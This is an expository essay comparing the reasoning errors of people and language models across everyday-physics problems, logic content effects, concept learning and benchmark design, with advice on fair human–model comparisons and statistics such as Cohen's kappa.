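People were right 93% of the time when an action changed an object's state and 77% of the time when a similar action did not. When Ali knocked over a full glass, 95% said the table got wet, but 38% also said so when the glass was empty. Compass directions were the hardest. If a box is east of Ali and he turns around, the box is still east of him, but only 36% of people said so. Many of the rest probably treated east like left, which does change when someone turns around.

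Models had trouble with many of the same categories as people. For gemma-4-12b, a fairly small open model from Google, the correlation with people's accuracy across categories was 0.89. But correlation doesn't measure differences in overall accuracy. A model that scored exactly 20 points below people in every category would still have a correlation of 1.

Category averages also hide disagreements about individual problems. The table gives results from the June version. The last column shows how much of the variation in human accuracy across problems the model's right and wrong answers predict.

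| Model | Accuracy | Human variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 59% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 53% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 52% | 2% |

The two strongest models resemble people less than some much weaker models do, but some weak models, such as Llama, aren't human-like either. Part of the difference is statistical, because DeepSeek-R1 missed only about 45 problems, too few for its errors to track human difficulty very closely. It also wrote longer reasoning for problems that people got wrong more often, which suggests that some of the same problems were harder for it even when it answered correctly.

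Each person answered 55 problems, so only about 18 people answered each problem. Human accuracy on a single problem is therefore a rough estimate, which limits how well any model can predict it.

### Coffee and stew

Studdiford and Lupyan also wrote six sets of 16 problems in which only one noun changes, and gave them to another 175 people. In one set, some food or drink is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. According to the October version, 79% of people said that coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% said that stew does, although the stove heats neither. Perhaps people associate coffee with cooling on a table and stew with heating on a stove.

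The figure for stew needs some caution. The June version describes people as relatively accurate about stew and systematically wrong about broth. A share below 1% is also surprising with only two options, because a few careless clicks would push it higher.

"Warmer" may not be a mistake. Readers aren't told that the stew is hot, and stew from a refrigerator would warm up on the table. They might also assume that the stove is in the story for a reason, and imagine that Ali is about to heat the stew. Answers to the original soup problem fit this second explanation. Only 31% said that soup on the table gets colder, but 95% chose the table when told that the soup got colder and asked where it had been. Once people know the outcome, they have no reason to imagine Ali heating the soup.

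Other problems have doubtful expected answers too. In one, Ali throws a bowling ball that is close to him, and the expected answer is that it is still close to him afterward. Only about 10% of people chose that answer.

At least one expected answer is wrong. In that problem, Milwaukee is south of Mark, who walks either west or east and ends up northeast of Milwaukee. He must have walked east, as 73% of people said, but the answer key lists west. Gemma 3 27B also slightly favoured east, so the mistake in the key makes people and the model appear to share an error. A few problems like this would barely change the average scores. Ambiguous problems could matter more if people and models tend to interpret them the same way.

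### Whether people were careless

Online workers paid to answer dozens of short questions may answer carelessly, so Studdiford and Lupyan excluded 20 of the original 162 people for failing attention checks or answering too quickly. They then tested a second group and, later in the same session, repeated the problems each person had got wrong. This group had 70 people according to the main text but 49 according to the methods section.

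The correlation between accuracy on the two occasions was 0.60. The odds of getting a problem wrong the second time were 3.84 times as high for people who had got it wrong the first time as for people who had got it right. For example, if people who got a problem right the first time had a 20% chance of missing it the second time (odds of 1 to 4), people who got it wrong would have a 49% chance (odds of 3.84 to 4). If everyone had been guessing, the odds would have been the same for both groups.

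This comparison requires repeating some problems that people got right, but the paper describes repeating only those they got wrong. Still, the results suggest that many errors weren't random, though they were less stable than those of the physics students Halloun and Hestenes interviewed.

After the second attempt, people also had to justify their answers in writing. These justifications could show whether someone who said the stew gets warmer had misunderstood heat or imagined a different scene, but the paper quotes none of them.

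### The same effect in logic problems

Psychologists use the term "content effect" for the influence of a problem's subject matter on reasoning that should depend only on its structure. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people and models on three kinds of logic problem. In one kind, they had to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example:

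- All students read. Some people who read write essays. So some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. So some students are professors.

Neither conclusion follows, because the readers who write essays or teach might not include any students. But people accept the first argument more often because its conclusion is believable. Lampinen and colleagues found this bias in people and in every model they tested.

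Another kind of problem was the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test it, someone has to turn over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 3 instead of the 7, although nothing on the other side of the 3 could break the rule. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and they have to decide whose age or drink to check.

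Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier research in which even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the abstract versions right. Mathematicians know that "if D, then 3" doesn't mean "if 3, then D", so this looks like a knowing–doing gap in experts, though the researchers didn't first ask them to state the principle. The larger models generally did better than people on this task, but the subject matter affected the models more than it affected people.

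Content effects persist in newer models but depend on how much the model writes before it answers. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured them as

content effect = accuracy when belief and logic agree − accuracy when they conflict

Belief and logic agree when a valid argument has a plausible conclusion or an invalid one has an implausible conclusion. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it got 99% of these cases right but only 64% of the conflicting ones, a content effect of 35 points. With step-by-step reasoning, the effect fell below 10 points. For the newer Qwen3-14B, the effect fell from 21 points to 1.4.

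Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a possible cause inside the models. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and the changes in those numbers that correspond to "valid" and to "plausible" were similar. Adding the "plausible" change to a model's activity made it label invalid arguments as valid, so the two concepts interfere with each other. Nobody can run the same experiment on a person. Researchers usually explain the human bias as a quick intuitive judgment competing with slower, deliberate reasoning.

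Content effects were still a problem in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry to a competition that penalized models when believability influenced their judgments of validity.

### Switching off parts of a model

Studdiford and Lupyan wanted to know what makes a model's errors resemble people's. They studied attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. The analysis works roughly as follows:

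1. Take a problem in which a painting is north of Ali. Make one version with an irrelevant change, such as a statue instead of the painting, and another with a change that alters the answer, such as "in front of" instead of "north of".
2. Find the heads that respond most to irrelevant changes (content heads) and those that respond most to relevant ones (abstraction heads).
3. Switch off one group of heads and have the model answer the problems again. For comparison, do the same with randomly chosen heads.
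4. Measure how closely the model's results still correlate with people's.

The models have content heads, which respond to details like "painting", and abstraction heads, which respond to the relation between the objects. In gemma-4-12b, switching off content heads left the correlation with people about 0.20 lower than switching off abstraction heads, and 0.21 lower than switching off random heads. Across 15 models, the differences were 0.14 and 0.12. So agreement with people depends more on content heads than on abstraction heads.

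Switching off the content heads might reduce agreement simply by damaging the model. This seems unlikely in gemma-4-12b, which favoured right answers more strongly with its content heads off than with the random heads off. Across the 15 models, however, switching off content heads did weaken the preference for right answers, so general damage may explain some of the lost agreement.

The effect was larger on the sets of problems where only one noun changes, with differences of 0.45 and 0.61. This is to be expected, because only the noun could make one problem in a set harder than another, so a model that stops responding to nouns can no longer match the differences in difficulty that people show.

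The June version instead identified the heads that most influenced a different model's answers, and found that irrelevant changes affected those heads more than relevant changes did. Activity in these heads predicted human accuracy, but not significantly better than activity in randomly chosen heads did.

All of this is evidence about causes in models. The lost agreement shows that sensitivity to content helps a model match people, but not that people produce their answers in the same way. Similarly, deleting the humidity readings from a weather program would make its forecasts less accurate, but this wouldn't show that the atmosphere runs a program.

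### Whether both match patterns

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models reason about everyday situations by a form of pattern matching. On this view, people associate "north" with the situations in which they have met the word, so the other words in a problem affect how well they use it. The alternative is that people have an abstract model of how the world works, with a single concept of "north" that applies in the same way to a painting and a statue.

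The differences between nouns are evidence against an abstract model that people apply perfectly. But someone with such a model still has to work out what scene a few short sentences describe, and the nouns can influence that step. For example, someone who understands heat well may picture the stew in a pot on the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan mention a related explanation that their experiments don't rule out, that people reason from a model of the world but have limited time, memory and computing power.

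Some predictions of the pattern-matching account also fail. It explains why people do better with compass directions when the scene involves a city (61%) than a nearby object (50%), since people more often say that a city is to the north. By the same reasoning, left and right should be easier with nearby objects, but people scored 68% with nearby objects and 75% with distant places. Studdiford and Lupyan write the opposite in their discussion. People also did better when a man was north of Ali than when a lake was, although people more often say that a lake is to the north. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict which changes of wording will matter.

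Pattern matching need not be shallow, either. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, report that language models can turn "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The nonsense words have no meaning, so the models must rely on the structure of the text. But if pattern matching includes patterns this abstract, it becomes harder to say what behaviour would be evidence against it, because a system that matched sufficiently abstract patterns would answer just like one with an abstract model.

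The human results weaken the argument that a model can't be reasoning because an irrelevant word changes its answer, since by that standard many people wouldn't be reasoning either. The results are less direct evidence about knowing–doing gaps, because nobody stated a principle first. Most adults could presumably say that turning around doesn't move a box, just as most can say what makes a number even, but without asking them we can't calculate how often people who can state the principle fail to apply it.

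### Guessing a rule from a few numbers

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found less similarity on a different task, the number game, in which people see up to four numbers and decide which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to the same concept. The study took existing human answers for 255 sets of examples, gave the same sets to the reasoning model o1-mini, and compared the answers of both with a statistical model of how someone might weigh the possible concepts.

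The statistical model gives more weight to concepts that contain fewer numbers. If *n* examples all fit a concept that contains *s* numbers, the probability of drawing those examples from it is

1 / *s*<sup>*n*</sup>

For example, 15 and 70 are both multiples of 5. There are 20 multiples of 5 up to 100, so the probability of drawing these two numbers from them at random is 1/400. Both numbers also fall in the range from 15 to 70, which contains 56 numbers, so the probability of drawing them from that range is 1/3,136. The multiples of 5 are therefore about eight times as good an explanation, before we consider how plausible each concept was to begin with.

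With a single example, such as 15, people tended to include nearby numbers and some multiples of 5, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. The formula alone favors o1-mini's answer, because 15 has a probability of 1 under a concept that contains only 15. People seem to take into account that "just 15" is an unlikely concept. With more examples, o1-mini behaved more like people, but it still relied more on mathematical rules and less on similarity between numbers.

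In this game, people relied more on similarity and o1-mini more on rules. People and gemma-4-12b closely resembled each other on the everyday problems, but the two results are compatible because the tasks differ. People had to guess a concept in the number game, while in the everyday problems they applied knowledge they already had. The number game also has no single right answer, so o1-mini wasn't wrong to accept only 15. The human participants may have expected a broader concept because they knew the game was about guessing a concept.

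The results also depend on which model is tested. Bazigaran and Sohn tested three other models that weren't trained for reasoning. These generalized less systematically than o1-mini, so they weren't more human-like. On the everyday problems, the reasoning models GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate than people, but their errors matched people's errors less closely than those of some ordinary chat models did. Step-by-step reasoning also greatly reduced content effects in the logic problems. People may change in the same direction when they take longer. Lampinen and colleagues found that slower participants did better on the Wason task, though mainly on versions with realistic rules.

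## How to design a fair comparison between people and models

Studdiford and Lupyan gave people and models the same problems but did not ask either group to state a rule. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models for the rules but did not test people. A study that gave both groups the same problems and also asked them to state the rules could measure the conditional failure rate directly in each. Several of the many small choices in designing such a study can create or hide a difference between the two groups.

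### One study in four tasks

Suppose the study covers a dozen concepts, including the slant rhyme, Newton's third law and the rule that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. For each concept, the same people and the same models do four tasks:

1. State the rule in their own words.
2. Classify ten examples, half of which fit the rule.
3. Produce an example.
4. Judge that example later, when it appears among examples by others.

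A participant's later answers count only if graders accept their definition of the rule. If graders accept a vague definition from a participant who doesn't know the rule, that participant's errors will look like a gap between knowing and doing. At least two experts should therefore grade every definition against a written standard, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

Stating a rule may also remind people to use it. Researchers can measure this effect by having half of the people classify the examples before stating the rule. They can also run each model with and without its definition in the conversation. The run with the definition is closer to the situation of a person who has just written one and still remembers it.

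People judge their own examples a week later, and models do so in a separate query. A week won't make everyone forget, so people also report whether they recognize the example as theirs. Experts label each example independently, which shows where a failure occurred:

| The example | Later judgment | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the rule | Accepted | Nothing |
| Fits the rule | Rejected | The judgment |
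| Breaks the rule | Rejected | The production |
| Breaks the rule | Accepted | Both, perhaps because of one consistent wrong idea |

The examples in the classification task should not appear in the models' training data. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of theirs from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Later models may have been trained on those poems, so a new study needs new examples, which researchers should keep offline until the test.

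Several experts should label these examples too. Dropping the examples they disagree on gives a clean answer key but makes the test easier than ordinary life, where unclear cases are common. It is better to score the unclear examples separately and report how often a single expert departs from the majority. A model that departs from the majority no more often than a single expert does has not clearly misapplied anything.

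The answer most ordinary participants give can't replace the experts' answer. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people and 20 models on 960 questions about images. Even when people could look at an image for as long as they liked, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong.

### Competence, performance and equal preparation

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should take the same precautions with machines that psychologists take with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but in a puppet show they look longer at an object that floats in midair than at one that rests on something. They seem to know that unsupported objects fall, and they may drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

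A fairer test can also confirm a difference. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, but that could be because of its vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the underlying ability.

Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison with machines fairer: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one of his examples, an image classifier labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". Nobody would call it that unprompted, but the classifier had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance.

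In the four-task study, people and models should both be allowed to answer "I don't know", because students can leave answers blank and models rarely do.

Unequal preparation can reverse the result of a comparison. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes a test of nested grammar with sentences like "The keys that the man by the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with the distant "keys". Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this type. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in their prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

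This result undermines the claim that people are better at nested grammar, but it doesn't show how much of either group's success came from the preparation. People might have done much worse without training. In the four-task study, people and models get the same written instructions and the same two practice questions with answers, which go into the model's prompt. The practice questions use a concept that is not in the test, because an example of a tested concept, such as a slant rhyme, could teach someone that concept.

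A task can also demand something independent of the ability under test, which *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* calls an auxiliary demand. The paper describes a dispute about letter puzzles, which models solved well with the normal alphabet but less well with a shuffled one. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a program to help.

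For haikus, the obvious auxiliary demand is counting syllables. As a control, researchers can ask how many syllables a line has without mentioning haikus. If a model miscounts there too, its errors on haikus don't show that it has the wrong idea of a haiku. However, someone who wants to defend a model (or a student) could find an auxiliary demand behind any failure. Researchers should choose the control questions before the test, and attribute failures to a demand only if they disappear when it is removed.

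### Which people, and under what conditions

The human group should include novices, students who have recently learned the concepts, and experts. Novices show which errors people make before teaching, but few may get past the first task. Only four of Tall and Vinner's 70 first-year students could formally define a limit. At that rate, researchers would have to test 1,750 students to find 100 whose other answers count. Recently taught students are the most informative group because many can state a rule they don't yet apply reliably. Experts mainly help check the questions, since a question that experts often miss may be faulty.

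*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to test people in comparisons with machines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models, calls for reports to state the number of people tested, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

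Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests with questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people it was based on.

An experiment by Kang and colleagues shows how much testing conditions can affect the comparison. People got 67% of the questions right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. They got 81% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people under the first condition, but only six did under the second. Kang and colleagues recommend the second as the standard for comparisons because it best matches how researchers test models.

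Unlimited time does not guarantee a person's best performance. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, but people in this experiment reached 60.6% at best. They saw the images at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to make out.

In a test of concepts, the closest equivalent to viewing time is the amount of working allowed. People could answer half the questions quickly in their heads, and the rest with paper and no time limit. Models could answer immediately or use their reasoning mode. These conditions aren't equivalent across people and models, but they would avoid comparing a student's quick answer with a model's extended reasoning.

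Payment affects both effort and willingness to guess. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people difficult questions along with AI advice that was deliberately wrong. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people rely less on the advice, answer more accurately and decline to answer more often. The four-task study could add a point for a right answer, subtract one for a wrong answer and give zero for "I don't know". A blind guess on a yes-or-no question would then score zero on average. The models' prompt needs to include the same scoring rule, because otherwise it wouldn't indicate whether wrong answers lose points.

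### People who secretly use a chatbot

Participants who take the test online can ask a chatbot for the answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran short surveys with 250 people in mid-2025 and looked for signs of this, such as pasted text. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific, one recruitment site, and over 80% on another, Amazon Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

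*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) reports more direct evidence from people who used ChatGPT every week and donated their chat histories. Of these people, 68% had used it on a study at least once, but it appeared in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The most frequent 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The histories exclude other chatbots, so the true rate may be higher. Rates also differ between tasks, and a request to define a concept seems especially tempting to paste into a chatbot.

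This could create a knowing–doing gap where none exists. Suppose 60 people know a rule and misclassify 10% of the examples. Another eight don't know it, so they paste in a chatbot's definition and then guess, which makes them wrong half the time. The conditional failure rate for all 68 is

(60 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.50) / 68 = 0.147

The eight people raise the rate from 10% to about 15%. If they used the chatbot for every task instead, the study would partly compare models with models.

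Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin found no signs of AI use among 50 Prolific users who received this request, but they had suspected so few users who didn't receive it that the difference could be chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites evidence that such requests, and obstacles such as showing the instructions as images, reduce AI use but don't eliminate it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of Xu and Malkin's data. A supervised room is worth the cost for a study that depends on who can state a rule.

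### Gaps that come from slips

Suppose everyone in the study understands every rule and states it correctly, but misses each application question 10% of the time through a slip. The conditional failure rate is then 10%, even though everyone has the concept. A 10% rate therefore doesn't show that 10% of people lack the concept, or that a model lacks it 10% of the time.

Other ways of counting make the same slips look worse. Doubling the error rate, as Mancoridis and colleagues do for yes-or-no questions, gives a potemkin rate of 0.20. If we ask how many people misapply the rule at least once in ten questions, the answer is

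1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.65

Slips also produce incoherence. If people give a wrong example 10% of the time and misjudge an example 10% of the time, their judgment will conflict with their intention in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). Slips of about 6% in each task would be enough to produce the 11% average for the nine models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, but not GPT-4o's 32%.

Repeating questions helps to separate slips from settled errors. The table shows two groups that look identical on the first attempt.

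| Source of the errors | Wrong the first time | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slips on 10% of questions | 10% | 1% |
| One person in ten has a misconception about the question | 10% | 10% |

People may remember their first answer, so researchers should test them again later with a closely matched question. With models, researchers can repeat the identical question in separate queries. This shows only how much one model varies, so the study also needs several models from different developers.

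Small differences between groups take a lot of data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 15%, researchers need nearly 700 independent answers from each group. Ten answers from one person aren't fully independent, because someone with a misconception may get several wrong for the same reason. A study that asks each person ten questions therefore needs more than 70 people.

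### Whether people and models miss the same questions

To check whether people and models fail on the same questions, we can count how often a person and a model are both right or both wrong. But two test-takers who are usually right will agree often by chance, so researchers use Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>obs</sub> − *p*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected if the errors were independent. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 questions right, a model gets 70 right, and they agree on 70 questions.

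| Outcome | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 60 |
| Only the person right | 24 | 20 |
| Only the model right | 14 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 10 |

The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.08/0.38, or about 0.21. Kappa is much lower than the 70% agreement because most of that agreement comes from both being right most of the time.

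Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain kappa in terms of copying in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two test-takers are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.21 is what we would see if one copied 21% of its results from the other and was otherwise independent. If their accuracy differs, kappa can't reach 1. In the example, the person and the model can agree on at most 90 questions, so kappa can't exceed 0.28/0.38, or 0.74. If a model gets everything right, kappa is zero however many errors the person makes, so the measure is of little use for a model that gets nearly everything right.

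Estimates of kappa are also imprecise. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.21 runs from roughly 0 to 0.4. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 questions, the interval can be about 0.2 wide, and that many reported differences between vision models are too small to be reliable.

To interpret the result, we need the same figure for pairs of people. A model with a kappa of 0.21 resembles a student about as much as another student does if two students typically have a kappa of 0.25 with each other, but not if they have 0.6. The human figure also depends on the test conditions. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the average kappa between one person and the majority of the others ranged from 0.37 after a glimpse to 0.63 when people saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time.

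A more accurate model isn't necessarily more humanlike. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, points out that accuracy and kappa can vary independently. Kappa also doesn't reflect which wrong answer a person or model gives, so a study of misconceptions also has to compare the wrong answers themselves.

### What different results would show

The possible results of the four-task study bear differently on whether the gaps differ in kind or only in pattern:

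| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Models fail more often, but on questions that people also find hard | A difference in pattern, in frequency |
| Kappa is near 0 between people and models but clearly higher between people | A difference in pattern, in location |
| People repeat their errors, while a model's errors change from one query to the next | A difference in pattern, in consistency |
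| People produce bad examples and reject them, while models produce good ones and reject them | A difference in pattern, in direction |
| Models make an error that no one who stated the rule makes | A possible difference in kind |
| Rates, questions and wrong answers all match | No difference in behaviour, though the causes may differ |

Testing whether models make a kind of error that people never make requires the largest human group, because a small group can easily miss a rare error. The group also has to include people who are likely to make the error, such as tired people and recent beginners, and not only experts.

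Finding out why people and models fail requires changing the task. If a model stops failing once the question supplies the syllable counts, but people still fail, then the model was failing because of counting and people were failing for some other reason. A hint that helps only one group would also be evidence that the causes differ, provided it doesn't give away the answer.

### Knowledge read from inside a model

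Some measures of what a model knows have no good human counterpart. One is the probe in *Interpretability without actionability*, a simple classifier that scored 98.2% at spotting medical hazards from a Qwen model's internal activity. The model's written answers detected 45.1% of the hazards, and the study reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points.

The two figures are on different scales. The 98.2% is an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and the figure doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a case a hazard. The 45.1% is the share of hazards detected at one particular threshold. A model that called every case a hazard would detect 100% of hazards without distinguishing them from harmless cases.

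We can put the model's answers on the probe's scale. The model flagged 65 of the 144 hazards and correctly passed 84.4% of the 256 harmless cases. For yes-or-no answers, with ties counting half, the AUROC is the average of these two rates:

(45.1% + 84.4%) / 2 = 64.8%

On this scale the gap is 33 points, not 53. It might shrink further if the model gave each case a graded score, as the probe does.

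The mix of cases may also have helped the probe. Physicians wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients, and only 12 of those were hazards. A probe that detected only which set a case came from, and nothing about its medical content, would reach an AUROC of about 83%. Scoring the two sets separately would remove this advantage.

The comparison has the same flaw as the original test of nested grammar, because the probe was trained on cases the physicians had labeled, while the model answered without any examples. A program also searched the model's answers for emergency-related keywords, so it could have missed warnings that used other words.

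Changing a model's internal activity gives better evidence that the model can use the information. The researchers pushed the activity in the direction that distinguished detected hazards from missed ones. At the strongest setting, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss four of the 65 it had detected. The model could therefore use the information about some of the hazards it had missed, but this method didn't get it to do so for most of them.

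In the four-task study, "knowing" means stating the rule, because people and models can both do that. Measuring models' knowledge with a probe instead would define knowledge differently for models than for people. Internal measures are more useful afterward for finding out why a model failed on a question that people answered correctly.

### Reliability instead of likeness to people

One can argue for dropping the comparison with people altogether. A hospital that uses a model to flag dangerous messages needs to know how many the model misses. The model in that study missed more than half, which would be just as unacceptable if tired nurses missed the same ones. A strange error that no person would make may not matter much if it happens once in a million cases. People also aren't always a standard worth meeting, since some adults say that 798 is an odd number.

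Similarity to people can be a disadvantage if a person is there to catch the model's mistakes, because errors unlike the person's own are easier to catch. In the kappa example, the person and the model were both wrong on 10 questions out of 100, compared with six if their errors had been independent.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* allows human abilities as a starting point but not as a requirement. A model's method should be judged by how widely it works, whether or not it resembles the human one. For example, a model that adds numbers by a general method people don't use can still add, but a model that looks up memorized sums can't, because it would fail on new ones.

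Similarity to people still matters in practice, because people have to predict where a model will fail. If a model's errors on different tasks aren't correlated the way a student's are, developers have to test it on every kind of task they want it to do. Measuring reliability alone also can't settle the argument that a model lacks understanding if it fails in ways no person would.

### An ideal reasoner as the yardstick

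Another option is to compare a model with the best that anyone could do with the same information. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) does this with a simulated electronics importer. Each week for 26 weeks, a model reads figures on stock, shipping, suppliers and demand, writes a diagnosis of the situation, and places an order. The figures don't directly show the underlying problems, such as a congested port. A separate model checks whether the diagnosis names the right problems.

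The ideal reasoner is a program that reads the same weekly figures. It calculates how probable each hidden trouble is, simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the order with the lowest expected cost. At the other extreme, a simple rule ignores all the warning signs and always restocks to a fixed level. The skill score places a model between them:

skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the ideal reasoner)

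In one simulation, the simple rule cost \$9,101, the ideal reasoner \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved \$562 of the \$2,169 that reading the signs could have saved, which gave it a score of 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan ran four models on 50 simulations each:

| Model | Troubles named | Average skill | Ran out of stock in weeks when it named a real trouble |
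|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

The models named the troubles about equally often but differed greatly in cost. On average, Grok and DeepSeek did worse than a rule that ignored the troubles.

Deb and Krishnan call the last column the knowing–doing rate, but it measures the gap poorly. Grok has the lowest rate but the second-worst skill score. A model can avoid running out of stock by overspending on protection, as DeepSeek did when it responded to a two-week canal closure with far more stock than it needed. All four models also ran out more often in weeks when they named a trouble than when they missed one, probably because severe troubles are easier to notice. The skill score avoids both problems because it counts the cost of doing too much as well as too little.

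Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that the ideal reasoner has the exact probability that each trouble will start or continue, while the models get only a description in words. A model might correctly name a congested port but lack information about how long congestion tends to last. Part of its lost skill would then come from missing information rather than a failure to act.

An ideal reasoner adds nothing to an answer key when the task is to apply a definition, such as that of a haiku or a triangle, because it would always be right. It is a more useful baseline when the right action depends on uncertain evidence. People can be measured against it too, since experienced stock managers could run Deb and Krishnan's simulations and be scored on the same scale as the models. In one simulation, Claude recognized that the port was congested but counted the goods stuck there as available stock, and ordered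 nothing while its shelves were empty. Deb and Krishnan tested only models, so nobody knows how many managers would do the same.
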